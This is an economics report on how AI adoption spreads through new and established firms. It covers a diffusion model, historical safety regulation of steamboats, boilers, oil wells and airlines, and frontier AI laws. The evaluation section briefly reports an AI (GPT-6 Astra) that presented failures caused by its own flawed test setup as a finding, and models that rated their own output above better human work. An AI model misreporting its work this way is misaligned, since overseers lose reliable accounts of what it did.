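Many AI-native startups appear to be suppliers of this kind. Bena and colleagues used AI to classify startups from their websites and other public information. Of the startups founded in 2023 or later that they could classify, 43 percent were AI-native. Among AI-native startups, 57 percent built AI into products for a particular industry or type of work. The classification does not record who bought the products, but almost all potential customers for a product designed for hospitals or insurers are established organizations.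 A rapid increase in such startups could therefore speed up conversion by incumbents.

In business software, startups and incumbents compete more directly. PitchBook's *Clash of the Titans* (2026), a report for investors, estimates that the potential market it examines will grow from $65 billion to $190 billion by 2030. In a market growing that fast, established suppliers can lose market share while their sales increase. If sales matched PitchBook's figures and these suppliers' share fell from 90 to 40 percent, their sales would rise from about $59 billion to $76 billion.

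Survival rates will not be informative for some time. A startup founded in 2024 is at most two years old and may still be funded by its investors. Gupta and colleagues found that more exposed startups were 21 percent more likely to receive venture capital, which can keep a company open even if revenue from customers doesn't cover its costs.

### The advantages of incumbents and model developers

An established firm can rent the same AI as a startup and already has customers. It may also hold years of records that make the AI more useful, as KPMG's files on past software migrations did. Large customers often want proof that a system meets their security and compliance rules, which a company with a long history can supply more easily. The law also protects incumbents in some professions. In most American states, only lawyers may own a law firm, and licensed accountants must own most of an auditing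 firm.

These advantages are weakest where adopting AI would undermine the incumbent's own business. A law firm that charges by the hour loses income if AI halves the hours, while a startup that charges a fixed price gains. Arrow's argument applies here again, but only while the law firm can expect to keep its clients.

Startups also face competition from the companies that supply their models, which can raise prices or sell similar products themselves. Only 1.3 percent of the AI-native startups that Bena and colleagues classified developed models or other basic AI infrastructure. About 44 percent depended heavily on other companies' models, and another 51 percent combined such models with substantial work of their own.

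Suppose a startup charges $20 a month for a writing assistant. For each customer, it pays a developer $12 for the underlying model, which costs the developer $6 to run. The developer therefore earns $6 per customer. If the developer sold its own assistant for $15, it would earn $9 per customer, before the costs of building and marketing the assistant. If the startup matched that price, it would have $3 per customer left to cover all its other costs.

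Some evidence on this competition comes from the tools that startups say they use in their own work. Bena and colleagues counted mentions of these tools in company blogs, job advertisements and similar sources. Model developers' own products received more than three-quarters of the mentions, with 49 percent for OpenAI, 22 percent for Anthropic and 6 percent for Google. Cursor, a startup's product, received 11 percent, nearly as many as GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, which received 12 percent. These counts don't measure sales, and startups that discuss their tools in public may differ from other customers.

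An AI model developer's power over startups is limited as long as several developers compete and a startup can switch between them or run an open-weight model itself. A startup that knows its industry well may also be hard to copy. OpenAI could build an invoicing product, but it would have to learn how thousands of companies handle late payments and disputed bills.

### Buying an old firm to rebuild it

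Some investors buy established service businesses, such as accounting practices, and reorganize them around AI rather than starting new firms. They gain customers, experienced staff and records that a startup would need years to build up. They can also make changes that the previous partners resisted. Where licensing rules restrict ownership, as in auditing, investors usually leave the restricted work with the licensed partners and buy the rest of the business.

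For example, an accounting practice might have sales of $10 million, staff costs of $6 million and other costs of $3 million, for a profit of $1 million. If AI cut staff costs by 20 percent, profit would rise to $2.2 million. A buyer who had paid a price based on the old profit would do very well. But if clients who provided a tenth of sales disliked the changes and left, profit would fall back to $1.2 million unless the buyer could cut costs further.

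An investor who buys an old firm has to manage the same disruption as any other owner. Replacing experienced accountants quickly could mean losing their knowledge, as happened at older American factories when they adopted AI. Borrowing to pay for the purchase would also leave less money to survive a temporary fall in profits. Buying several practices could help, because the investor could test a new method in one before using it in the others, as retail chains did with their branches.

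Takeovers had a mixed record in earlier periods, and there is not yet enough evidence to say how well new companies' purchases of established firms to rebuild around AI will work. If a new company buys and rebuilds a 30-year-old practice, official statistics will record it as an old firm that adopted AI, so they may not show how well these purchases work either.

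## What each route implies for the speed of adoption

Work organized around AI can become more common when new firms start with it, when established firms convert to it (sometimes under a new owner), or when firms that already work this way outgrow the others. A small model, using assumed round numbers, illustrates how much the speed of adoption depends on the mix of these three routes.

### An illustrative model

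Let a be the share of economic activity in firms that have reorganized around AI:

```
da/dt =  e(q − a)  +  c(1 − a)   +  s·a(1 − a)
          entry       conversion    faster growth
```

Here da/dt is the yearly change in a. Entrants take a share e of all activity each year, and a fraction q of them are organized around AI. Incumbents convert a share c of the remaining activity each year, and s is how much faster reorganized firms grow than other firms.

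Entrants add e × q of reorganized activity but take e × a from firms that had already reorganized. If entrants take 2 percent of activity a year (e = 0.02), all of them use the new organization (q = 1), and 10 percent of activity is already reorganized (a = 0.1), entry raises the reorganized share by 0.02 × (1 − 0.1), or 1.8 percentage points a year. The growth term is zero at the start, when there are no reorganized firms to grow, and largest when a is one half.

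Each row of the table starts from zero with e at 2 percent:

| Assumptions | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry only, q = 1 | 10% | 18% | 33% | 35 |
| Entry and conversion, q = 1, c = 8% | 39% | 63% | 86% | 7 |
| Entry and faster growth, q = 1, s = 10% | 12% | 28% | 63% | 16 |
| Entry only, q = 0.5 | 5% | 9% | 16% | Never |

AI would spread slowly through new firms alone because they replace so little of the economy each year. It can spread much faster through established firms that reorganize, because they start with nearly all the economic activity. Faster growth makes little difference in the first five years but a large difference by the twentieth year.

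If only half of entrants are organized around AI, entry alone can never take adoption past half, which is how the model represents recurring lock-in. The productivity J-curve would cause a different delay, because adopters might at first grow more slowly than other firms. If that growth gap, s, stayed at minus 2 percent, adoption by entry alone would take 50 years to reach half, even if every entrant were organized around AI (q = 1).

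### How fast each route has been

The best check on e comes from the computer era. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses Census data to track jobs in new American firms. Between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, or about 3 percent of all jobs, while older firms had a net loss of about 1 million a year. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later had 42.4 percent of all jobs.

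With e at 3 percent, the model would put that share at about 47 percent. This estimate is too high, partly because new firms as a group shrink after they open. Each year's entrants kept only about 80 percent of their original jobs after five years. An entry rate of 2.6 percent a year matches the 1998 figure, and at that rate new firms would account for half of all jobs after about 27 years.

Entry now seems to be slower. New American establishments had 949,000 jobs in the first quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would equal about 2.8 percent of the roughly 135 million private-sector jobs, but this includes new branches of old firms, so 2 percent is a reasonable guess for e. Esposito and Zhang cite studies in which AI increased the formation of new firms by 10 to 20 percent in the industries where it helps founders most. Even if e rose by 20 percent across the economy, to 2.4 percent, entry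 alone would still take 29 years to reach half. However, AI-native firms' share of jobs may understate their share of sales.

A value for q is harder to find. Among recent startups that researchers could classify from public information, 43 percent were AI-native, but most new businesses are not startups of that kind. The fraction could rise, as it did among North Carolina's new cotton mills when electricity spread.

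Earlier technologies give some idea of c. The table converts the figures for steam, electricity and computers into yearly rates, then shows how long adoption would take to reach half with e at 2 percent, q at 1 and s at zero:

| Conversion by existing businesses | Yearly rate | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| American water-powered mills that switched to steam, 1850s | 0.8% | 24 |
| Large computer sites that removed their last mainframe, 1989–1994 | 3.2% | 13 |
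| North Carolina factories that adopted electricity, 1915–1920 | 3.6% | 12 |
| Large computer sites that added substantial server capacity, 1989–1994 | 11% | 5 |

Only the last of these rates is above the 8 percent in the model, and neither adding servers nor installing electric motors required a complete reorganization. If incumbents reorganized around AI at 8 percent a year, they would convert faster than businesses did in any of the cases closest to a complete change.

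There is little evidence yet that s is large. American manufacturers that used more AI in 2017 had employment growth only about 2 percentage points above their sector's over the next four years. For s to be 10 percent a year, the advantage would have to be much larger.

The two routes may also differ in timing. Esposito and Zhang compared industries by how exposed their jobs were to automation. By 1982, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with job losses at older firms equal to 5 percent of the industry's 1978 employment, and job gains at newer firms of less than 1 percent. By 1998 the estimates were a loss of 9 percent and a gain of 6 percent, though neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. They found no such pattern for AI in job data up to early 2026. Their model predicts this absence if AI spreads gradually, but the data would look the same if AI had no effect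 on jobs.

### How much people still have to do

The conversion rate depends partly on how much of a job AI can finish without help. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test based on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

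The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These increases affect whether trying the AI first saves time. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, checking the AI's version takes one hour, and a person has to redo the project if that version fails. With a success rate of 2.5 percent, trying the AI first raises the average to 10.75 hours. The average falls to 9.4 hours at 15.8 percent, 6.9 hours at 41.3 percent and 2 hours at 90 percent. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm likewise uses AI for a task only if the computing, review and correction together cost less than human work.

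Checking the work also takes skill. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it to match human verdicts on earlier models. This judge then passed 17.9 percent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.25 percent. For one project, GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. The client had also ordered a 3D model, which was crude and malformed, but a judge had to open it to see that.

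The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would an employee's (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and their work on every task would still have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

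The next month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models had met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models, however, matched a contractor at analyzing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to be careful about letting AI check itself.

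If an AI scores well on a task but still makes some mistakes, an employee has to find and correct them, and a manager has to decide who does this and when. Once AI can do the whole task reliably, a firm can hand it over. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Adoption could therefore speed up suddenly even if models improve steadily. An AI that met an employee's standard on nearly everything might require little reorganization, since a firm could use it much as it would a new employee.

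### Whether AI will speed up its own adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to remain slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products (innovation), and the spread of those products through society (diffusion). Jotwell, an online law journal, gives the example of legal research. Building a better language model is invention, using it in a research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

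In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations, institutions and regulation limit how fast AI spreads, so that its use in safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do. They don't expect the effects to be small, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. In his presentation of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds a stage of adaptation after early adoption and stresses the gap between models and products.

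They also object that benchmarks measure progress in methods and are a poor guide to economic effects. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's tests partly address this objection because they use real work, but they leave out much of what an employee does, such as dealing with a client over several months or taking responsibility for a mistake.

A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The illustrative model supports part of this argument. After five years, adoption is 10 percent with entry alone and 12 percent if reorganized firms also grow faster, a difference that surveys could easily miss. After 20 years, the figures are 33 and 63 percent. Slow adoption so far is therefore weak evidence about the later pace, and it gives no reason to expect the pace to increase.

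Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI now excels, because both reward persistence and combining known ideas, and both allow results to be tested. If AI automated AI research, it could then improve very quickly.

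Some of Patel's evidence is about how fast AI companies have changed their own work. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside the company and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. These examples show that an existing organization can change within months. But Anthropic's staff understand AI unusually well, and they can test an idea about training a model much faster than a hospital can test a new way of treating patients.

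Patel forecasts what AI will be able to do, but the effect on adoption depends on how firms use those abilities. AI could plan and carry out the conversion of established firms, which would raise c. It could also run new firms that grow quickly, which would raise e and s. The next table gives illustrative values for each possibility. Neither Patel nor Narayanan and Kapoor proposed these values. In the last two rows, year zero is when AI first has the necessary abilities.

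| Assumption | e | q | c | s | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations and safety requirements hold adoption back | 2% | 0.5 | 2% | 0 | 27 |
| AI does most of the reorganizing in established firms | 2% | 1 | 30% | 0 | 2 |
| Firms run by AI enter and outgrow others | 5% | 1 | 2% | 30% | 5 |

The second row requires AI to speed up every slow part of a conversion. Suppose a company needs three years to redesign its work and software, then two more to obtain approvals and show that the new system is safe. If AI made the redesign ten times faster, the whole change would still take 2.3 years. A conversion rate of 30 percent a year is plausible only where approvals and testing are quick, or where AI can shorten them too.

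Patel also concedes that current models are less useful at work than their test results suggest. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered a reader who used AI every day in an ordinary job and had seen nothing like the progress described. Patel agreed that the models' weak learning abilities limit their productivity and rejected the idea that GPT-6 could already automate all office work. The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore more about the next few years than about the present.

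In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Entry alone, at 2 percent a year, would bring only about a quarter of activity into AI-organized firms by then, so even Erdil's slower forecast implies that established firms will convert or that new firms will grow much faster than usual.

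### Low starting costs and the obstacles that remain

AI is cheap to start using. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes, so a job in which it read two million tokens and wrote 100,000 would cost $20. A new firm can pay for each job as it arises, and the steam simulations suggest that a technology with a low fixed cost can spread quickly through small entrants.

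However, those simulations describe an industry in which almost anyone could open a mill and sell flour. A person with a cheap AI system still cannot open a bank or a hospital without a licence, and they would lack an established firm's records and reputation. Esposito and Zhang point out that AI can make a prototype cheaper to build, but the founder still has to find customers and get approvals.

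In the model, licences reduce e, while a lack of data or trust reduces both e and s, because customers move to new firms more slowly. Incumbents already have licences, data and trust, but these don't make a firm convert. If licences kept out every entrant and incumbents converted 8 percent of their remaining activity a year, adoption would take 9 years to reach half, or 35 years at 2 percent. Protection from entrants could also lower c, since by Arrow's argument a firm with secure profits may have less to gain from changing.

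A single average for the whole economy hides these differences. Suppose incumbents convert at 15 percent a year in one half of the economy, where there are few obstacles, and at 1 percent a year in the other half. The average is still 8 percent. Adoption reaches half of all activity in about 9 years, compared with 7 if every industry converted at the average rate, but it takes 24 years instead of 14 to reach three quarters. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about different industries, since AI could transform marketing or software while hospitals change slowly.

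The low price of AI probably matters most where customers can judge the result for themselves and a mistake is easy to correct. Elsewhere, startups that sell their systems to licensed firms would raise c instead of e.

### Why each technology spreads differently

The historical rates can help check whether an assumption is extreme, but they cannot show what c will be for AI. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that economists have concentrated on what general purpose technologies share, especially the cost of co-invention, and neglected how their benefits differ. For example, steam supplied power, and the internet made communication cheaper. Who adopts a technology depends on who needs what it provides as well as on who can reorganize easily.

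They illustrate this with the survey of American businesses' internet use in 2000. Complicated systems for managing internal operations were more common in large cities, where expert help was easier to find. Email and web browsing were more common among businesses in less populated areas, which co-invention costs alone would not predict. The reason is probably that communicating with distant firms was worth more to those businesses. Complicated systems that connected a business with outsiders were about equally common in both, which suggests that the higher benefit in remote areas offset the higher cost.

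Incentives between firms can also affect the speed of adoption. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study in which insurers that were integrated with their sales agents adopted the internet faster than those that relied on independent agents. An independent agent could sell a competitor's policy to a customer who had come through the insurer's website, so an insurer might have had good reason to wait even if it had the money and skill to adopt the technology.

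The results of adopting a new technology can depend heavily on local expertise. In another study that Agrawal and colleagues cite, some hospitals eventually cut their costs by adopting electronic medical records, but hospitals with few health-technology workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years later, with little benefit. AI might supply some of the missing expertise itself, which steam engines and electric motors could not do. This possibility is the strongest reason to expect conversion to be faster than before.

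Agrawal and colleagues describe AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, by which they mean using available information to fill in missing information. On this view, firms gain most if they make many uncertain decisions and can act on better predictions. This description fits a factory inspection system better than an agent that writes software or completes a freelance project. The benefit of AI has therefore changed while firms were still adopting it, so even evidence from AI's early years, such as the losses at older factories, may be a poor guide to how fast firms will adopt the newest systems.

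## How safety practice reached new and old firms before AI

When steam and electricity spread, safety practices had to reach both new and old firms, because many businesses that adopted these technologies did not understand the danger of explosions and fires. Governments, insurers and equipment makers each spread safer practices. Their success depended partly on whether their rules covered the equipment itself or only certain kinds of firm.

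### Steamboat boilers

The U.S. Congress first regulated steamboat safety in 1838, after a series of deadly boiler explosions. Owners had to have their boats inspected every year and their boilers every six months by inspectors appointed by a federal judge. The law hardly specified what made a boiler safe and relied mainly on punishment. Prosecutors could charge a captain, engineer or pilot with manslaughter if negligence caused deaths, and courts were to presume negligence whenever a boiler exploded.

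*Administration and “The Democracy”* (Mashaw, 2008) describes why the law failed. Owners paid inspectors $5 to inspect each boat and $5 to inspect its boilers, and the owner of a boat that visited many ports could choose the most lenient inspector. Juries would not convict crew members of manslaughter for simple negligence. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents reported that the presumption of negligence had driven many good owners out of the business and left it to less responsible ones. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that few victims sued, partly because steamboat owners typically had too little money to pay damages.

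In 1852 the U.S. Congress set up a much stronger system for passenger steamers. A federal board made detailed rules. Local inspectors licensed engineers and pilots, and tested each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The Act required inspectors to rate high-pressure boilers, "old or new", against the same standard, so an established company could not keep using a weak boiler just because it had bought it before the law changed.

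A newspaper summary of the inspectors' figures gave 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. The earlier figure came from newspapers, which probably exaggerated, since in the late 1850s they reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if the true number before the Act was half as large, deaths fell by about 60 percent while traffic grew.

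Langlois and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they divide explosions and the resulting deaths by the distance that passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers. The table averages their yearly rates:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1831 | 48 | 344 |
| 1832–1838 | 21 | 228 |
| 1839–1845 | 10 | 78 |
| 1846–1852 | 8 | 98 |
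| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

The explosion rate more than halved before there was any federal law, so the similar fall after 1838 is weak evidence that the first law worked. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of that law once they accounted for the long-term trend. The 1852 law did have an effect. They project that without it, explosions would have been more than four times as frequent in 1853 but less than twice as frequent in 1860. The law therefore seems to have sped up an improvement already under way. Better pumps, which kept boilers supplied with water while a boat was docked, became common shortly before 1852 and may explain some of the fall after that year.

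These figures do not separate new steamboat companies from old ones, so the evidence that the law reached both comes from its design. Its main gap was boats without passengers, which stayed under the weaker 1838 system for many years. Some owners of these boats still asked for inspections, and some refused to hire unlicensed engineers.

### Insurers and equipment standards

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers in factories and mills. In Britain, engineers and mill owners founded an association in Manchester in 1855 to inspect members' boilers. Membership was voluntary, and nearly 500 boilers exploded in Britain in the 1860s, killing more than 700 people. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, combined inspection with insurance. Because it paid for explosions, it had good reason to refuse to insure a dangerous boiler until the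 owner repaired it. It could inspect a new mill as easily as an old one, but it had no power over owners who did not buy insurance.

Uniform standards for boiler construction came later, and some manufacturers wanted them. In *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*, Meier (1903) describes how a committee of boiler makers met the federal steamboat inspectors that January to urge them to revise their rules. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state soon adopted its own boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers then wrote a model code, issued in 1915, which states and cities gradually made law.

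A code for building boilers protects a new firm well because its owner can buy a safe boiler without knowing how to design one. It protects an old firm less until the firm replaces its boilers, so inspection remains important. Boiler explosions eventually became much rarer, but better steel and the switch from steam engines to electric motors also contributed.

Fire insurers took the lead on electrical safety because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. In 1893 William Merrill, an electrical engineer who worked for insurers in Boston, went to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the world's fair. The next year, with insurers' support, he opened a testing laboratory in the city that became Underwriters Laboratories. In 1897 insurers, engineers and architects agreed on the National Electrical Code, a model set of wiring rules that many local governments later adopted.

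Firms of any age or size could rely on the laboratory and the code. A new shop and a fifty-year-old mill converting from steam could both buy tested switches and hire electricians who followed the code, and neither needed a safety department. But equipment standards cannot prevent every kind of misuse. A careless engineer could still let a well-made boiler run dry, so the 1852 law also required engineers to have licences.

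### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Making firms liable for accidents is an alternative to inspecting them, but the threat of liability has less effect on a judgment-proof firm, which has too few assets to pay for all the harm it may cause. The steamboat owners showed this weakness, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes it formally.

Suppose a firm has $1 million in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, but the firm can lose only its $1 million, so it expects to pay $10,000. It therefore has too little reason to take precautions, and it may enter a business that is too dangerous to be worthwhile.

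In Shavell's model, x is the cost of precautions, p(x) is the chance of an accident, L is the harm and y is the firm's assets. For a firm that cares only about its average costs and has to pay for any accident it causes:

```
Best level of precaution for society:  choose x to minimize  x + p(x) · L
Level the firm chooses if y < L:       choose x to minimize  x + p(x) · y
```

The table applies this to the example, with assumed figures for how much precautions reduce the risk:

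| Spending on precautions | Chance of accident | Total expected cost to society | Expected cost to a firm with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| $4,000 | 0.5% | $54,000 | $9,000 |
| $20,000 | 0.1% | $30,000 | $21,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.05% | $55,000 | $50,500 |

Society would be best off if the firm spent $20,000, but the firm does better by spending $4,000. A firm with $10 million would choose $20,000, because it would have to pay for all the harm.

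The problem is smaller if a firm is liable only when it has been negligent. If courts treat spending $20,000 on precautions as reasonable care, a firm that spends that much owes nothing after an accident. A firm with $3.5 million in assets would spend the $20,000, because spending only $4,000 and risking a lawsuit would cost it an expected $21,500 in total. If it were liable for every accident, it would spend only $4,000. A firm with $1 million in assets would still choose to be negligent.

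A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to buy insurance. Without precautions, full coverage would cost at least $100,000, and nine-tenths of that would pay for harm that the firm would otherwise leave to its victims. A government can make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can check the firm's precautions and adjust the price, the firm will spend $20,000 on precautions and pay a fair premium of $10,000. If the insurer cannot check them, the insured firm has no financial reason to take any, so the risk could be higher than with no insurance.

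Other remedies have their own drawbacks. A government can require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may exclude small firms that could afford the expected harm. Direct safety rules work even if a firm has no money, as long as the regulator knows what to require, but a firm that follows the rules still does not pay for the remaining risk. Courts can also hold a parent company or another richer party liable, which helps if that party can control what the firm does.

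The problem comes from having few assets relative to the possible harm, so it can affect established firms too. Shavell's examples include an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage. The problem affects new firms more often because most of them start small.

### Insurance for Texas oil wells

Texas provides a test of compulsory insurance. Many oil and gas firms there operate only one or a few wells. A badly managed well can contaminate groundwater, and its owner could avoid paying for the cleanup by going bankrupt. A 2001 law required firms to buy private coverage for damage that exceeded their own assets, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Insurers based the price on each firm's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

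*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to compare how small and large producers responded. Small firms caused substantially less environmental damage and produced less oil and gas. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped, but it may have cost society more than it was worth.

This is close to what Shavell's argument predicts if insurers can judge how risky a firm is. Firms had been able to leave some of their costs to others, and production fell when they had to pay more of them. The rule covered old and new producers but put more pressure on those with few assets. Higher costs could still make it harder for a small firm with a good safety record to grow.

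The requirement did not ensure that every firm could pay. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* describes how the oil company Weatherly later went bankrupt and left the state to cover almost all of a $10 million shortfall in the cost of plugging its wells. Weatherly had paid its top executives a combined $8.6 million in the year before the bankruptcy.

### When rules apply to only some lenders

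The insurance requirement applied to any producer that took on drilling risks. Other rules apply to only one type of firm, so business can move to competitors they don't cover. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) studied this in American mortgage lending in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*. Shadow banks are lenders that do not take deposits and so avoid many of the rules for banks. Their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and those that lent online grew especially fast.

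Buchak and colleagues studied four changes that made regulation stricter for traditional banks, including higher capital requirements and a change of supervisor. They compared how lending changed in places with more and fewer of the affected banks. Traditional banks' lending fell more where the rules restricted them more, and shadow banks replaced part of it. Using a model of the mortgage market, the researchers attribute about 60 percent of shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30 percent to technology.

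The local comparisons are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for these exact percentages. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* reports that an earlier version of the study put regulation's share at 55 percent and technology's at 35 percent. In both versions, lighter regulation mattered more than technology, even though the new online lenders appeared to be a technological success.

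The online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more in interest, or about $450 a year on a $300,000 loan, but they seemed to offer a better service. The results do not show that shadow banks treated borrowers worse. A shadow bank can be an old company, so its legal status mattered more here than its age.

Some rules still reached the online lenders. These lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee home loans that meet their standards. Like the boiler and wiring codes, those standards applied to the product, so the loans had to meet them whether or not the lender was a bank.

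### Whether new airlines were more dangerous

New firms are not always riskier. From 1978, the American government stopped controlling airline fares and routes, and many new companies began flying jets. Oster and Zorn, in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, list the newcomers' lack of experience among the main safety concerns at the time. However, the government kept its safety rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still had to certify every airline and inspect its operations.

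*Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviews the early evidence on the safety of new airlines. Nearly every study of total accidents found that they were no worse than established airlines. One study of 105 airlines estimated that, other conditions being equal, new airlines had less than half the accident rate of established ones, perhaps because regulators watched the new ones more closely.

Between 1979 and 1986, however, a passenger's risk of being killed was much higher on a group of 19 new airlines (1 in 870,000 flights) than on established ones (1 in 11.8 million). Yet only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, each in a single accident. The result also depends on which airlines count as new. Some studies counted World Airways, which had a very high fatal accident rate, as new even though it had flown charter flights before 1978.

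Evidence from the 1990s is less favourable to new airlines. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, compared jet airlines from 1991 to 1995:

| Events per 100,000 departures | Established airlines | New airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and less serious incidents | 5.05 | 7.59 |
| Near collisions in the air | 0.99 | 1.70 |
| Violations of flight rules by pilots | 2.46 | 1.48 |

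New airlines had a 50 percent higher rate of accidents and incidents than established airlines, but a lower rate of pilot violations. They also had a higher rate of near collisions, perhaps partly because of where they flew. Savage did not adjust for such differences but concluded that the new airlines were probably somewhat less safe. This meant an estimated 1.3 additional deaths a year, a small number because new airlines made only 145,000 of the nearly 7 million annual departures.

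New airlines made too few flights for fatal crash records to tell us much about their safety. At the average rate for large airlines in the mid-1990s, 145,000 departures a year would produce one fatal accident about every 20 years. A single crash could therefore make the group look extremely dangerous, even though several years without one would be almost no evidence of safety. Slides by Oster (2012) similarly conclude that the effect of new airlines was hard to assess but not large.

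An airline's finances may affect its safety as much as its age does. In an earlier study of 35 airlines, Rose found that when an airline's operating profit margin was 5 percentage points higher, it had about 5 percent fewer accidents and over 15 percent fewer fatal accidents the next year. The link was strongest for small and medium-sized airlines. This fits the judgment-proof problem, because the owners of a nearly bankrupt airline have little left to lose in a crash. But most of the data came from before 1978, when profitable airlines may have been safer because they could buy better aircraft sooner.

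Small commuter airlines flying short routes were much more dangerous than jet airlines in the 1970s. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules for their pilots, maintenance and equipment. Their passenger death rate from 1979 to 1985 was less than half the rate from 1970 to 1978, though Savage gives much of the credit to larger aircraft with better engines. Commuter airlines in the network run by Allegheny, a large established airline, had already matched the jet airlines' safety record. Rose doubts that their routes and aircraft alone explain this, so Allegheny may have passed on some of its practices.

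Applying the same rules to every airline also requires enough inspectors. Savage reports that the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, and the FAA admitted that it had not done most routine inspections while it certified new companies. Overall accident rates did not rise in those years. But in 1996, a plane operated by ValuJet, a new airline, caught fire and crashed near Miami. The airline had to stop flying after reports of maintenance problems, and the case exposed weaknesses in the FAA's oversight that government auditors had criticized for a decade.

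## Where oversight of AI takes hold, 2025 to 2026

An AI system often passes through several firms before it affects anyone. A developer trains a model, a start-up builds the model into software that ranks job applicants, and an established hospital uses the software to decide whom to interview. A safeguard in the developer's model can apply to both the start-up and the hospital, while a rule for hospitals affects the start-up only if the hospital requires the start-up to meet it.

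### Rules for model developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models. New York defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to IRMI, a publisher of reference material on insurance and risk. Performing that many operations would take 10,000 chips about 290 days if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, so a small company will not exceed the threshold by accident.

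The laws also have a revenue threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that California counts any company that has trained such a model as a frontier developer, and one with more than $500 million in annual revenue as a large frontier developer. The table compares these laws with rules that also cover firms using AI:

| Law | Whom it covers | Size threshold | Start date |
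|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | More duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | More duties above $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | More duties above $500 million | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Developers and deployers | None, but lighter duties for smaller firms | December 2027 for most systems |
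| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | None | January 2027 |
| California automated-decision rules | Deployers | About $28 million in revenue, or a test based on personal data | January 2027 |

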